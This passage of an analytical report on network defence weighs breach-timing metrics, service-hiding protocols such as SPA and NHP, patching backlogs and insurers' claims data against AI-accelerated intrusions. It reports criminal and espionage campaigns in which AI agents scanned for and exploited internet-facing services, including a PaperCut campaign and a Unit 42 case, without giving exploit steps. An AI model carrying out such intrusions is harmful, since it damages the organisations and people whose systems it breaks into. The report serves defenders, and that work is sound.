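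CrowdStrike measures time to exploit from the publication of a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that, among flaws with such code, 88% of the exploitation the company observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's publication. Sophos's median for the same interval was 296.5 days in the earlier period. Attackers may have become faster between the two periods, but the firms also seem to count different things. Sophos includes only incidents its responders handled, whereas CrowdStrike's observations can include early tests. In one burst of activity in April 2026, about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were related to testing with the public code. CrowdStrike (2026) says the rapid exploitation predates the most advanced AI models, but expects them to shorten the interval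 further.

### Breakout and hand-off times

CrowdStrike's 2018 report gave an average breakout time of 1 hour 58 minutes. The company describes the latest fall, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65% increase in speed, which is a 40% cut in time. An intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder reaches a second machine. The average therefore excludes intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine and thieves who never need a second one. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data from online applications in under five minutes, without lateral movement.

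CrowdStrike has also changed its account of what drove the speed. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) linked the 29-minute average and the 27-second record to AI. In September its chief executive, George Kurtz, called the 27-second case "human speed with better tools" and declared that breakout time was over as a measure. He was speaking at the company's conference, where it was promoting products to police AI agents. According to Columbus, the company is still debating what should replace breakout time.

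The hand-off time applies to attacks in which one criminal group breaks into many organisations and passes the access to another, which may then deploy ransomware. The median fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection. The second group may not start work for some time after that. In one case Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off between groups, up from 4% in 2022.

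Better cooperation between criminals is enough to explain the 22 seconds, without any AI. The figure still matters because defenders may dismiss the first infection as minor. Mandiant advises them to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and clear the infection before the second group begins.

### Whether AI changed the picture in 2026

Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. It found attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware, but attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. AI could still have made many ordinary intrusions easier. Sophos reached a similar view. Its responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video that the target reported promptly, although Sophos acknowledges that AI use in phishing emails is nearly impossible to prove.

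The 2026 evidence is different, although most of it comes from companies that sell protection. In September, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the company had tracked 26 cases involving AI agents in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). By 21 October, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many agent-run intrusions in the second half of the year as in the whole first half. One of these attackers compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. In December, researchers at Palo Alto Networks said such attacks were increasing demand for incident response (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*).

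AI-run breaches therefore now happen regularly, but their share of all breaches is unknown. CrowdStrike's threat hunters send customers more than 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or about 3,000 a month. Not all of these are intrusions, so they can't be used to calculate an exact share, but 26 cases in a month look like a small minority. The true number may be higher, because investigators can't always tell an agent from a person. In all four campaigns that CrowdStrike described in October, the attackers had left their agents' files open to the internet.

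Intrusion activity in CrowdStrike's data rose by only about 4% in the year to June 2026, compared with 27% the year before. The company had widened its count to include automated attacks as well as manual ones. That year ended before the surge CrowdStrike reports for the second half of 2026, so the slowdown is weak evidence against a later effect of AI. CrowdStrike also reports that AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. Those leads include legitimate agents run by customers, so the ratio reflects the hunters' workload rather than the number of AI attacks.

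The AI-run intrusions were not always faster than earlier ones. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a 2026 Unit 42 case in which agents helped an attacker breach a corporate network in under ten hours. The fastest attackers Unit 42 had described in February took 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, though the two figures may not cover the same steps. Amazon's security chief said an agent completed an attack on one of the company's decoy systems in 12 minutes 42 seconds, but decoys are designed to let attackers proceed.

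Mandiant has not yet published its annual figures for 2026. Median dwell time could fall without any improvement in detection if extortion gangs use agents to finish their attacks sooner. It could also rise for years if spies use agents to enter more networks and stay hidden, as victims discover those intrusions.

The nine-day median for intrusions that victims found themselves is a better guide to detection than the overall figure. Taking nine days to detect an intruder is far too slow against the PaperCut agents, which took over whole networks in minutes or hours. But the median covers intrusions from 2025, includes intruders of every kind and leaves out companies that stopped an intruder at once. To judge how well detection works against AI intruders, investigators would need to separately record the time from first access to containment for agent-run intrusions, including those that defenders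 cut short.

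## Hiding services from anyone not yet authenticated

Dwell time and breakout time are both measured from an intruder's first access, which concealment aims to prevent. The PaperCut campaign shows the appeal of concealment. Patching could not have protected the earliest victims, but a print server that did not respond to unauthenticated users would not have turned up in a scan.

Most services have to answer connection attempts from strangers. A program that accepts connections listens on one of a computer's 65,535 numbered ports, and a scanner finds it by trying the ports and noting which ones answer. A firewall can silently discard these attempts, but it must still let in legitimate users, who may connect from addresses that aren't known in advance, such as a home or hotel. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, doesn't hide the service either, because it starts only after the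 service has answered. Strangers can therefore attack any flaw in the code that runs before the login.

### Three generations of knocking

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026) divides techniques for hiding services into three generations: port knocking, single-packet authorization and the Network-infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP). The Alliance is an industry body that promotes NHP, so its comparison may favour that protocol.

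In port knocking, the client tries several closed ports in an agreed order. The firewall logs and discards each attempt. When a program on the server finds the sequence in the log, it opens the real port to the client's address for a set period. Until then, a scanner finds only closed ports. A sequence of three ports has about 280 trillion possibilities, so guessing it is impractical. However, the client sends the sequence unencrypted, so anyone who can watch the traffic can repeat it.

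Single-packet authorization (SPA) replaces the sequence of packets used in port knocking with one encrypted packet that proves who the client is and specifies the service it is requesting. The server checks the packet without replying and, if it is valid, opens the port to the client's address. The open-source program fwknop keeps the port open for 30 seconds by default, which is long enough to start a connection. That connection can continue after the port closes to new connections. A timestamp and a random value in the packet prevent an eavesdropper from reusing it.

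The Alliance lists several practical drawbacks of SPA. The clocks of client and server must roughly agree, or the server will reject legitimate users. The client gets no confirmation that its packet worked, so it has to keep trying to connect. The protected machine usually checks packets itself, which uses computing power when many users arrive at once. Opening a port to an address may also let other people reach the service while the port is open, because a whole office or hotel may share that address.

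The software-defined perimeter (SDP) builds SPA into a system for whole organisations. A central controller checks the user and the device, then instructs a gateway in front of the application to accept that client. The client gets access to particular applications, not the whole network. Neither the controller nor the gateway responds until it receives a valid packet.

NHP keeps this division of labour and updates the cryptography. Benfeng Chen, who leads the open-source project OpenNHP, specifies the protocol in *Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In this design, the client first sends an encrypted "knock" with the user's identity, a fingerprint of the device and a list of the services it wants. An NHP server checks the knock and queries the organisation's identity system. If that system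 approves the request, the server instructs an access controller near the service to open a path for that client. The server then sends the client the service's address and an access token, which the client presents to the controller.

Chen recommends a default session of four hours, after which the controller closes the path, though the server can end a session earlier. Meanwhile, a scanner gets no reply from the service, and NHP can also keep the service's name out of public DNS. Unlike SPA, NHP confirms a successful knock.

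Chen's draft leaves some doubt about how well hidden the NHP server itself would be. The handshake it recommends for most deployments has three messages, and the client identifies itself only in the third. A server that followed this pattern literally would have to answer a stranger's first message, which would reveal that an NHP server was there, but not what it protected. Another handshake in the draft avoids this by putting the client's identity in the first message, but the client must already know the server's public key.

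Many companies instead buy a private-access broker, usually sold as "zero trust network access". A small connector next to the application opens an outgoing connection to the broker's cloud service, so the application needs no port open to the internet. The user logs in at the broker, which checks the user's rights and joins the user's connection to the connector's. The broker itself must be reachable from the internet, so its customers still depend on a service that anyone can find.

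| Technique | What the client sends | Who checks it | What opens, and for how long | What a scanner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port knocking | Attempts on closed ports in a secret order | A program on the server | One port, for a set time | Closed ports |
| SPA | One encrypted packet | The server or a gateway | One port, for 30 seconds by default in fwknop | No reply |
| NHP | An encrypted knock, then a token | A separate NHP server and the identity system | A path to the approved service, for four hours by default | No reply from the service |
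| Private-access broker | A login to the broker | The broker and the identity system | A connection to one application, for as long as policy allows | The broker, but not the application |

### The dark forest argument

Chen's case for NHP takes its central image from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, in which unseen hunters destroy any civilisation that reveals its position, so the survivors stay silent. Chen argues that AI is turning the internet into such a "dark forest". The reasoning has four steps:

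1. AI makes it nearly free to find services and exploit their flaws.
2. Attackers will therefore attack every service they can see.
3. A visible service is therefore a vulnerable one.
4. Services should therefore be invisible by default.

The claim about cost is only partly about AI, because scanning was already cheap. In 2013 researchers at the University of Michigan released a scanner that could check one port on every public IPv4 address in about 45 minutes. AI has mainly reduced the cost of turning a discovered flaw into a working attack. The Alliance cites systems that write exploits for newly published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes at about a dollar each. It also cites a 2024 study in which agents running GPT-4 exploited 87% of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, but the study tested only 15, and the success rate fell to 7% without the published descriptions. Newer models are far more capable,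 and the PaperCut attack supports the claim better, because the attacker went from an empty workspace to a real victim in under four hours.

Some of the Alliance's evidence doesn't bear on the argument. It writes that the time from discovering a vulnerability to exploiting it has fallen "from days to seconds", and supports this with CrowdStrike's breakout times. Breakout time starts once the intruder is inside, so it doesn't measure how soon attackers reach a visible service. The Alliance also quotes the consultancy Gartner's prediction that the future of security lies in "preemptive capabilities" and not in detection and response, but a prediction isn't a measurement of either defence.

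Cheap attacks make it likely that attackers will try most visible services. The agent that Unit 42 studied compared product families by how many installations it could find online, so visibility directly affected its choice of targets. But attackers still skip some targets. That agent sampled only a small fraction of the installations it could see, and the PaperCut attacker told its agents to avoid some countries. As attacks become cheaper, attackers have less reason to skip any.

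The step from "attacked" to "vulnerable" is the weak one. Login requirements helped to keep Unit 42's agent out of visible systems that were running a vulnerable version. For a single service, the chance of a break-in from the internet is

P(break-in) = P(found) × P(attacked, if found) × P(success, if attacked)

In a dark forest, the first two factors are close to 1 for a visible service, so its risk depends mainly on the chance that an attack succeeds. Hardening can reduce that chance without hiding the service. Hiding a service therefore helps most when hardening leaves a large or unknown risk, as with a zero-day flaw or an old system whose maker no longer releases fixes. It adds little protection to a simple, well-maintained service that rarely has serious flaws.

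One advantage of concealment doesn't depend on these probabilities. The Alliance notes that common SPA tools use 128-bit encryption keys. A million machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would take about five million billion years on average to find one. Cheaper or faster attack labour makes no practical difference to this time unless someone finds a weakness in the cipher or its implementation, but attackers do gain from looking for ways around the key.

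### Routes that hiding leaves open

A shop can't hide its website from customers, and a mail server has to accept messages from strangers. NHP requires software and keys on every client device, which suits employees and regular contractors but not the general public. In *Why Zero Trust Needs to Start at the Session Layer* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance promotes NHP with a slogan that ends "No visibility, no attack surface". A hidden service may present no attack surface to a stranger, but it does to an intruder using an authorised machine, and an organisation's public services remain exposed to everyone.

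Part of a public website can still be hidden. The Guardian Project's *IETF119 Conference Report* (2024) describes a scheme that lets a web server offer protected pages that outsiders can't tell from pages that don't exist. Unlike NHP, this scheme was adopted by an IETF working group, in 2022. By 2024, Google and a Belgian university had written their own implementations, which worked with the Guardian Project's. But the public web server remains exposed, so attackers could still get in through a flaw in its software.

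Concealment works well against a stolen password if the client must also hold a secret key. If the British Library's terminal server had ignored every device without a valid key, the gang could not have logged in with a stolen password alone. Multi-factor authentication could also have stopped such a login, but it would have left the server's software exposed to exploits.

A hijacked device is harder to deal with, because malware on an employee's laptop can use the laptop's keys. Chen lists compromised devices with valid credentials among the threats NHP does not protect against, along with malicious insiders, social engineering and attacks made after access is granted. The recommended session lasts four hours, and the slowest AI-run PaperCut takeover took less than two and a half, so an agent on an authorised laptop could finish a similar attack before the first session expired. The NHP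 server can end the session early, but only if someone or something detects the intruder.

Fallback logins can also weaken the key. Chen's draft lets users who fail a check with a physical security key or similar device use one-time passwords, recovery codes, or codes sent by text message or email instead. An attacker who can trick a user or a mobile operator into handing over such a code may not need to defeat the stronger check. The risk depends on whether the server still requires a registered device key.

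Suppliers create two further gaps. Contractors who maintain a hidden system need access to it, so their laptops and accounts become part of its attack surface. The hidden server also opens its own connections to fetch software updates, so if an attacker tampers with an update at the supplier, the server will download and install it.

The Alliance also recommends NHP inside company networks, saying that hiding limits the damage from one breached device "by eliminating lateral movement paths". It is reasonable to say that hiding limits the damage, since an intruder on a reception computer can't attack a payroll server that doesn't respond to that computer. But the intruder can still reach whatever the computer's user is allowed to reach, and many machines on a corporate Windows network need to communicate with its domain controllers. Some PaperCut victims ran the print software on the domain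 controller itself, so the agents that broke in there didn't need lateral movement to reach it.

These gaps limit how many intrusions concealment could prevent. Attackers first got in through exploits in 32% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, and concealment could have stopped only the exploits aimed at services that did not need to be public. It could also have stopped some logins with stolen passwords, so the share it could have prevented might exceed 32%. Nobody has published a breakdown that would allow a better estimate.

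### Flaws in the gateway

A hidden service relies on another component to decide who may see it, and that component has to process packets from strangers. Chen's comparison with TLS lists NHP's window of vulnerability as "None", on the grounds that nobody can connect without authenticating. This overlooks the NHP server, which must read and check a knock before it knows who sent it. OpenNHP is written in Go, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors but not mistakes in the logic that checks identities.

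VPN gateways show how serious such flaws can be. A VPN gives remote users an encrypted connection into a private network, and its gateway usually responds to anyone who contacts it. In January 2024 the software company Ivanti disclosed two flaws in its VPN gateway that together let outsiders run commands without logging in. Attackers were already exploiting them. At the end of that month CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to disconnect the product within about two days. The SonicWall flaw that dominated Sophos's incident data was in firewalls that often double as VPN gateways. Gateways are also hard to monitor, as the long-lived BRICKSTORM intrusions on network appliances showed.

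Zero-trust products have had similar problems. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, the security firm AmberWolf described flaws in products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. The Zscaler and Netskope flaws let attackers bypass authentication. An attacker who can pose as an authorised user doesn't need to find the hidden application, because the broker connects them to it.

Despite these cases, a gateway can still make an organisation safer overall. Take a hypothetical company with 20 exposed services, each with an independent 2% chance a year of being breached from the internet. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the company hides all 20 behind a gateway that has a 5% chance of failing, and an attacker who passes it still has to exploit a service, the chance of a breach falls to about 1.7%. If passing the gateway is enough to get into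 a service, the chance falls to 5%.

The gain depends on two conditions. The company must keep patching the hidden services, or the combined chance will move towards 5%. The gateway must also be harder to break than the services it protects, even though it is a more valuable target because one flaw exposes them all. SPA and NHP help with the second condition if the part that strangers can reach is small and simple. A VPN gateway with a public login page, a web interface and years of accumulated features gives attackers much more code to examine. A defender can also put SPA or NHP in front of an existing VPN gateway.

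Concentration also creates risks that don't involve an outside exploit. The Alliance acknowledges that if the NHP server goes down, legitimate users may lose access. Its version of NHP can use cryptography in which a central authority generates everyone's private keys. This makes keys easier to distribute, but anyone who takes over that authority could obtain every private key.

### The charge of security through obscurity

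Critics have long called port knocking "security through obscurity", meaning protection that fails once attackers learn how it works. The objection goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system, with only the key having to be secret. A leaked key is easy to replace, but replacing a whole system is slow and expensive.

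Moving a service to an unusual port fails Kerckhoffs's test, because an attacker who knows the trick can quickly scan the other ports. Port knocking does better, since its sequence is a kind of key that the owner can change. But the client reveals this key to any eavesdropper each time it knocks. SPA and NHP, when properly implemented, pass the test. An attacker who knows the server's address, has read the source code and has recorded every packet still can't produce a valid knock without the key.

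NHP does rely on obscurity to protect services against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. Chen argues that attackers can't target services whose addresses they can't discover. But addresses can leak through old directory records, network logs or a compromised user's computer. Somebody who knows the address can make the connection leading to it unusable by filling it with traffic, even if the server never answers and the key still keeps intruders out of the service.

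The criticism that hiding a service is security through obscurity also applies to owners who stop maintaining what they have hidden. A secret key limits who can reach an unpatched server, but an attacker who hijacks a laptop with a valid key can still exploit the server's flaws.

### How much testing NHP has had

LayerV, which sells a commercial version of OpenNHP, has overstated how established the protocol is. LayerV's *OpenNHP* calls the protocol "a recognized internet standard" based on an Internet-Draft from January 2026, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. Chen's January draft and the April version that replaced it were both individual submissions, and neither had entered any of the IETF's publication streams. The April version was due to expire on 25 October 2026. Its intended status was "informational", so even publication would not have made it a standard. LayerV also says that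 the specification includes formal security proofs, but the April draft contains none.

OpenNHP's best-known test took place around an IETF hackathon in Vienna on 18 and 19 July 2026. The project put a demonstration server on the internet and published its address, source code and specification. On the hackathon page (IETF, 2026), the project invited people to find hidden services, bypass authentication and try AI-assisted attacks, among other goals. The page describes the event as collaborative, not competitive.

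Nobody reported a breach before authentication, according to *They Had a Month to Break OpenNHP. Nobody Got In* (Posey, 2026). Posey discloses that he is chief executive of LayerV, which sponsored the project's participation, and says the result doesn't make the protocol unbreakable. The month in the title is how long the server had been online before the event. Chen announced the challenge to the IETF's mailing lists on 6 July, 13 days before the hackathon ended, so the people best placed to find flaws in the protocol may have had less than two weeks.

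Posey gives no number of attackers, attempts or hours, and doesn't say whether anyone used an AI agent. Without such figures it is hard to know how much confidence to draw from the result. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that the chance of a serious, discoverable flaw was 50%. Let f be the chance that, if such a flaw existed, somebody would have found and reported it during the test. After a test with no reports, the chance that the flaw exists is

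(1 − f) / (2 − f)

If many skilled people tried hard and f was 80%, the chance falls from 50% to 17%. If a few visitors ran ordinary scanners and f was 10%, it falls only to 47%. An attacker who found a valuable flaw might also have kept quiet about it, which would make f smaller. Posey's account doesn't mention a prize for reporting one.

Reports on other security tests include more of the information needed to interpret a failure. AISI publishes how many attempts each model made on its cyber ranges and how much text it could process in each. Commissioned audits usually describe their scope. SRLabs' *OpenVPN v2.7 Security Audit* (2026), a 51-page public report prepared for the OpenVPN community, includes an engagement overview, a threat model and recommendations. An audit can still miss flaws, but readers can see what the auditors set out to examine.

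The OpenNHP challenge also left out the attack routes that matter most once the protocol works as intended, such as hijacking an authorised laptop, because participants received everything except a valid key. There appears to be no independent measurement of how many break-ins NHP prevents in real organisations. Researchers could get closer to one by putting identical servers on the internet, hiding half of them, and giving AI agents the same time and budget to attack each group. Some agents would have to start on an authorised user's machine.

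## Closing and hardening what attackers can reach

Closing a service removes its flaws, whereas hiding it leaves them in place. If a service has to stay, its owner can harden it. Most of these measures are in place before an attack begins and work as well against fast intruders as against slow ones. Patching is an exception, because each time a new flaw is published, owners have to patch it before attackers exploit it.

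| Measure | Step it blocks | Does it depend on the defender's speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a service off the internet | First access through that service | No, once done |
| Retiring unsupported devices | First access through flaws nobody will fix | No, once done |
| Patching | First access, and later steps that use the same flaw | Yes, for every new flaw |
| Safer defaults, memory-safe code | Exploits that rely on weak settings or memory errors | No |
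| Least privilege | Stealing credentials, taking over the domain | No |
| Phishing-resistant login | First access with a stolen password | No |
| Segmentation | Lateral movement | No, for the routes it closes |

### Closing services and retiring old devices

Remote access is a good place to start. At-Bay, an American insurer, reports in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) that attackers got in through a VPN or remote desktop service in 87% of its ransomware claims in 2025. VPNs alone accounted for 73%, up from 38% in 2023. A third of the claims began with equipment made by SonicWall. Akira, the gang behind most of those attacks, looked for the device and paid little attention to who owned it. Ransomware claims from firms with under $25 million in revenue rose by 21%.

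Closing a service means giving the employees who used it another way in, such as a private-access broker. Defenders also have to keep checking what is exposed, because somebody may later reopen a port or put a test server online and forget about it.

Devices whose makers no longer release fixes should also be removed, since their owners can't patch them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies of which security measures work. In one, by the insurer Coalition, firms running unsupported software were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, the highest ratio in that study. At least one of the two reviewers works for Coalition. Cheap AI labour probably makes old devices more dangerous, because any new flaw it finds in them will stay unpatched.

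### Why patching depends on speed

The best-known figures on patching come from the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). For the first time, exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 31%. Stolen credentials accounted for 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Verizon attributes the change more to patching backlogs than to AI, but expects new AI models to make the problem worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

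CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have already used. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the previous year's median at 32 days and adds that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than before.

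These figures cover all kinds of systems, but Verizon's 2025 report looked separately at VPNs and other internet-facing devices. Owners had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in these devices, and took a median of 32 days to do it, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of vulnerable installations were still unpatched four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. The median time from detecting a vulnerable installation to fixing it stayed at nine days. A nine-day median is consistent with 43 days for a full fix if owners patch most copies of a flaw quickly and a few much later. Those few matter because an AI agent that tries every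 address on a list needs to find only one unpatched copy.

Defenders fixed more installations in 2025 than in 2024, but the number needing fixes grew faster. Qualys counted 295.8 million installations affected by catalogued flaws in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025. By the percentages above, owners fixed about 216 million within four weeks in the first year and 343 million in the second, an increase of 59%. The number still unfixed after four weeks more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. Part of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, so the percentages are a better guide than the totals.

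Verizon suggests that these records may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that relies on human triage, approvals and scheduled maintenance. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated patching, which Qualys sells. Some support comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which has less at stake. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the broker compared thousands of firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and linked automated patching to lower risk. The PaperCut timings also support automation. The agents reached their first real server four days after the fix came out, so a team that took nine days to patch would have been too late.

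Automatic updates can also break systems. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Owners test updates partly to avoid such failures, but testing gives attackers more time.

### Shorter deadlines for government agencies

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days and to check whether anyone got in before the patch. Under its directive, BOD 26-04, these are flaws that meet four criteria: the system is publicly exposed, attackers have already used the flaw, they can fully automate the attack, and it gives them control of the system. Lower-risk flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, according to Paubox, and some can wait for the next system upgrade. One reason CISA (2026) gives for the directive is that AI may further shorten the time between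 a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes.

At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the order's three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA hopes this ranking will free staff from low-risk patches so that they can install the urgent ones sooner.

Patching within three days would have been just in time to stop the PaperCut agents. It would also have helped the agency that intruders breached in 2024. They broke into the second server nine days after CISA listed the flaw they used as exploited, when the agency was still within the patching deadline then in force.

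It is uncertain whether agencies can keep to the new deadlines, which they have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today, CyberScoop reports. The directive that set up the catalogue did not penalise agencies for missing its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. An agency may be able to gain time by taking a vulnerable system off the internet, because public exposure is one of the four criteria.

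### Censys's case for exposing less

Zakir Durumeric, who helped create the fast internet scanner of 2013, makes a broader case for closing services. He now runs Censys, a company that maps what organisations expose to the internet. In Censys' *You Can't Out-Patch AI. You Can Out-Reduce It*, he argues that patching was workable only while serious flaws were scarce and hard to find, and while defenders had time to react once a flaw became public. AI makes flaws easier to find and exploits easier to write, so defenders face more flaws, with less time to patch each one and less time to contain an intruder who gets in.

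Durumeric thinks AI will eventually block attacks in real time but isn't dependable enough to do so yet. He also concludes that defenders can't keep up by trying to patch faster. He says organisations should expose only what they have a strong reason to expose and are committed to maintaining and monitoring. For services that must stay reachable, he recommends requiring an identity check first, through a broker or single-packet authorization.

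The services that remain online still need patches, so Durumeric's argument is strongest as a case for having fewer systems to patch. A team that can patch ten exposed servers a day would need 20 days for 200 servers but only two days for 20. Doubling the team would only cut the time for 200 servers to ten days, so closing nine servers in ten helps much more. The advantage shrinks if the owner can update all the servers automatically at once.

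Businesses go online to be reached, which limits how much they can close. Woods and Seymour distinguish reducible attack surface, which a firm can remove by technical means, from irreducible attack surface, which comes with its size and type of business. In one study they reviewed, the number of addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Hosting is an extreme case because these companies exist to put other people's websites online. A law firm or manufacturer can probably close a larger share of what it exposes.

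Many organisations also don't know what they have online. Censys estimates that many are unaware of up to 80% of their external attack surface, but it sells a product that finds such systems, and 80% is an upper figure, not a typical one. Another vendor, Arctic Wolf, examined more than 800,000 machines and other IT assets and reports, in a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive, that 18% were outside their owners' patch or configuration management and 17% were invisible to older scanning tools. CISA, which has no product to sell, also treats the problem as real. Its directive requires agencies to label every exposed system and confirm their internet addresses and domain names each quarter. Not knowing what is online hampers patching as much as closure, so it isn't a reason to prefer patching.

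### Safer software and narrower access

Software makers can prevent some flaws from reaching the user. A product with safer defaults requires a login and keeps risky features off until the owner turns them on. Such settings helped defeat the agent that Unit 42 studied.

Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust and Go, prevent errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Google has reported that the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after it began writing most new code in these languages. Software buyers have to wait years for such improvements, and the languages don't by themselves prevent other kinds of mistake, such as the two Ivanti flaws of January 2024.

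Least privilege means giving each person and program only the rights they need. It limits what an intruder gains from a successful exploit, including a zero-day. Some PaperCut victims had in effect given the print software control of the whole domain. Running it under a restricted account on a separate machine would have left the agents more work after the same exploit, though they might still have found another route.

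Phishing-resistant login prevents attackers from getting in with a stolen password. The user's phone or security key holds a secret that never leaves the device, and uses it to sign login requests only from the genuine site. A fake login page therefore collects nothing an attacker can reuse, and using AI to write more phishing messages or try more passwords doesn't help. Malware on a device where the user is already logged in can still get around this protection.

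Controls on individual accounts work very well. Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%, and a Google study in which device-based checks stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted ones. Results for whole organisations are much weaker, possibly because an organisation that protects most of its logins may leave out the one an attacker uses. The British Library protected most of its logins but left out its terminal server.

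Estimates of how many attackers log in and how many use exploits vary widely. Verizon's figures cover many kinds of breaches, whereas Rapid7, a security vendor, counts its own investigations. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives Coalition's figures for ransomware claims. Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware.

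| Source | Cases | Exploited flaws | Stolen or weak logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% |
| Rapid7 | Investigations, 2025 | 24.6% | 43.9% |
| Coalition | Ransomware claims, 2025 | 38% | 27% |
| Sophos | Survey of ransomware victims, 2026 | 18% | 23% |

In the Sophos survey, malicious email and phishing accounted for another 50%, but At-Bay attributes none of its 2025 ransomware claims to email. One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker may phish a password and later use it on a VPN, so one firm records the message as the cause and another records the VPN. In all of these counts, as in Mandiant's data, exploits account for a minority of break-ins.

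Segmentation limits how many machines an intruder can reach after a break-in. In an undivided network of 100 machines, an intruder on one can try to attack the other 99. If the owner splits the network into ten equal groups and blocks traffic between them, the intruder can reach only the nine others in its group. Real networks need exceptions for shared services such as logins, printing and backups, and each exception is a possible route between groups. A segmented network can also be quicker to restore, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body. It is hard to tell from claims data how many attacks segmentation stops, because Marsh McLennan does not list it separately among the 12 controls it tracks.

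### What insurers' claims show

Insurers know which customers suffered losses and can scan their customers' networks from outside, so they can compare firms that expose remote access with firms that don't. Coalition (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) uses more than 100,000 policy years from 2021 to early 2025, where a policy year is one firm insured for one year.

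| Insurer | Firms compared | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | VPN login page exposed, or not | Cyber incident | 3 to 4 |
| Coalition | Remote desktop exposed, or not | Claim | 3 to 8 |
| At-Bay | On-site VPN, or cloud VPN or none | Ransomware | Nearly 4 |
| At-Bay | Cisco or Citrix VPN, or none detected | Ransomware | Nearly 7 |

The ratios are large, but the yearly risks are modest. In 2025, 1.54% of Coalition's customers made a claim of any kind. The rate for firms without an exposed VPN page was almost certainly no higher, so a ratio of four implies a rate of at most about 6% a year for exposed firms.

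The ratios also overstate what a firm would gain by closing a service, because firms that close services differ in other ways, such as their size and how carefully they maintain their systems. Coalition's customers with more than $100 million in revenue make claims five times as often as smaller ones, and large firms are probably more likely to run their own VPN equipment. An insurer that doesn't compare firms of similar size will therefore attribute some of the effect of size to the VPN. At-Bay blames complexity, outdated settings and missed patches for much of the VPN risk, according to SC Media's *On-premises VPNs up odds of ransomware victimization*, and a firm that neglects its VPN probably neglects other systems.

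A made-up example shows how far this could distort the figures. Suppose half of all firms are careless and make four times as many claims as careful firms, whether or not they expose remote access. If 60% of the careless firms and 10% of the careful ones expose it, the exposed firms will have 1.9 times the claim rate of the others, even though exposure did no harm. A ratio of four would need a much stronger hidden difference. So carelessness might explain a good part of the insurers' ratios but probably not all of them. The 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims that began with remote access are better evidence, because the insurer identified how the attackers got in, though some of them would have found another way in if that one had been closed.

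Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* allows a rough comparison between surface reduction and detection. It combines the broker's questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divides the claim rate of firms without the control by the rate of firms with it. The last column below adds the share of claims that would disappear if every firm adopted the control, assuming the whole ratio is cause and effect. This share is s(r − 1) / (1 + s(r − 1)), where s is the proportion of firms lacking the control and r is the ratio.

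| Control | Ratio | Firms lacking it | Claims avoided if fully causal |
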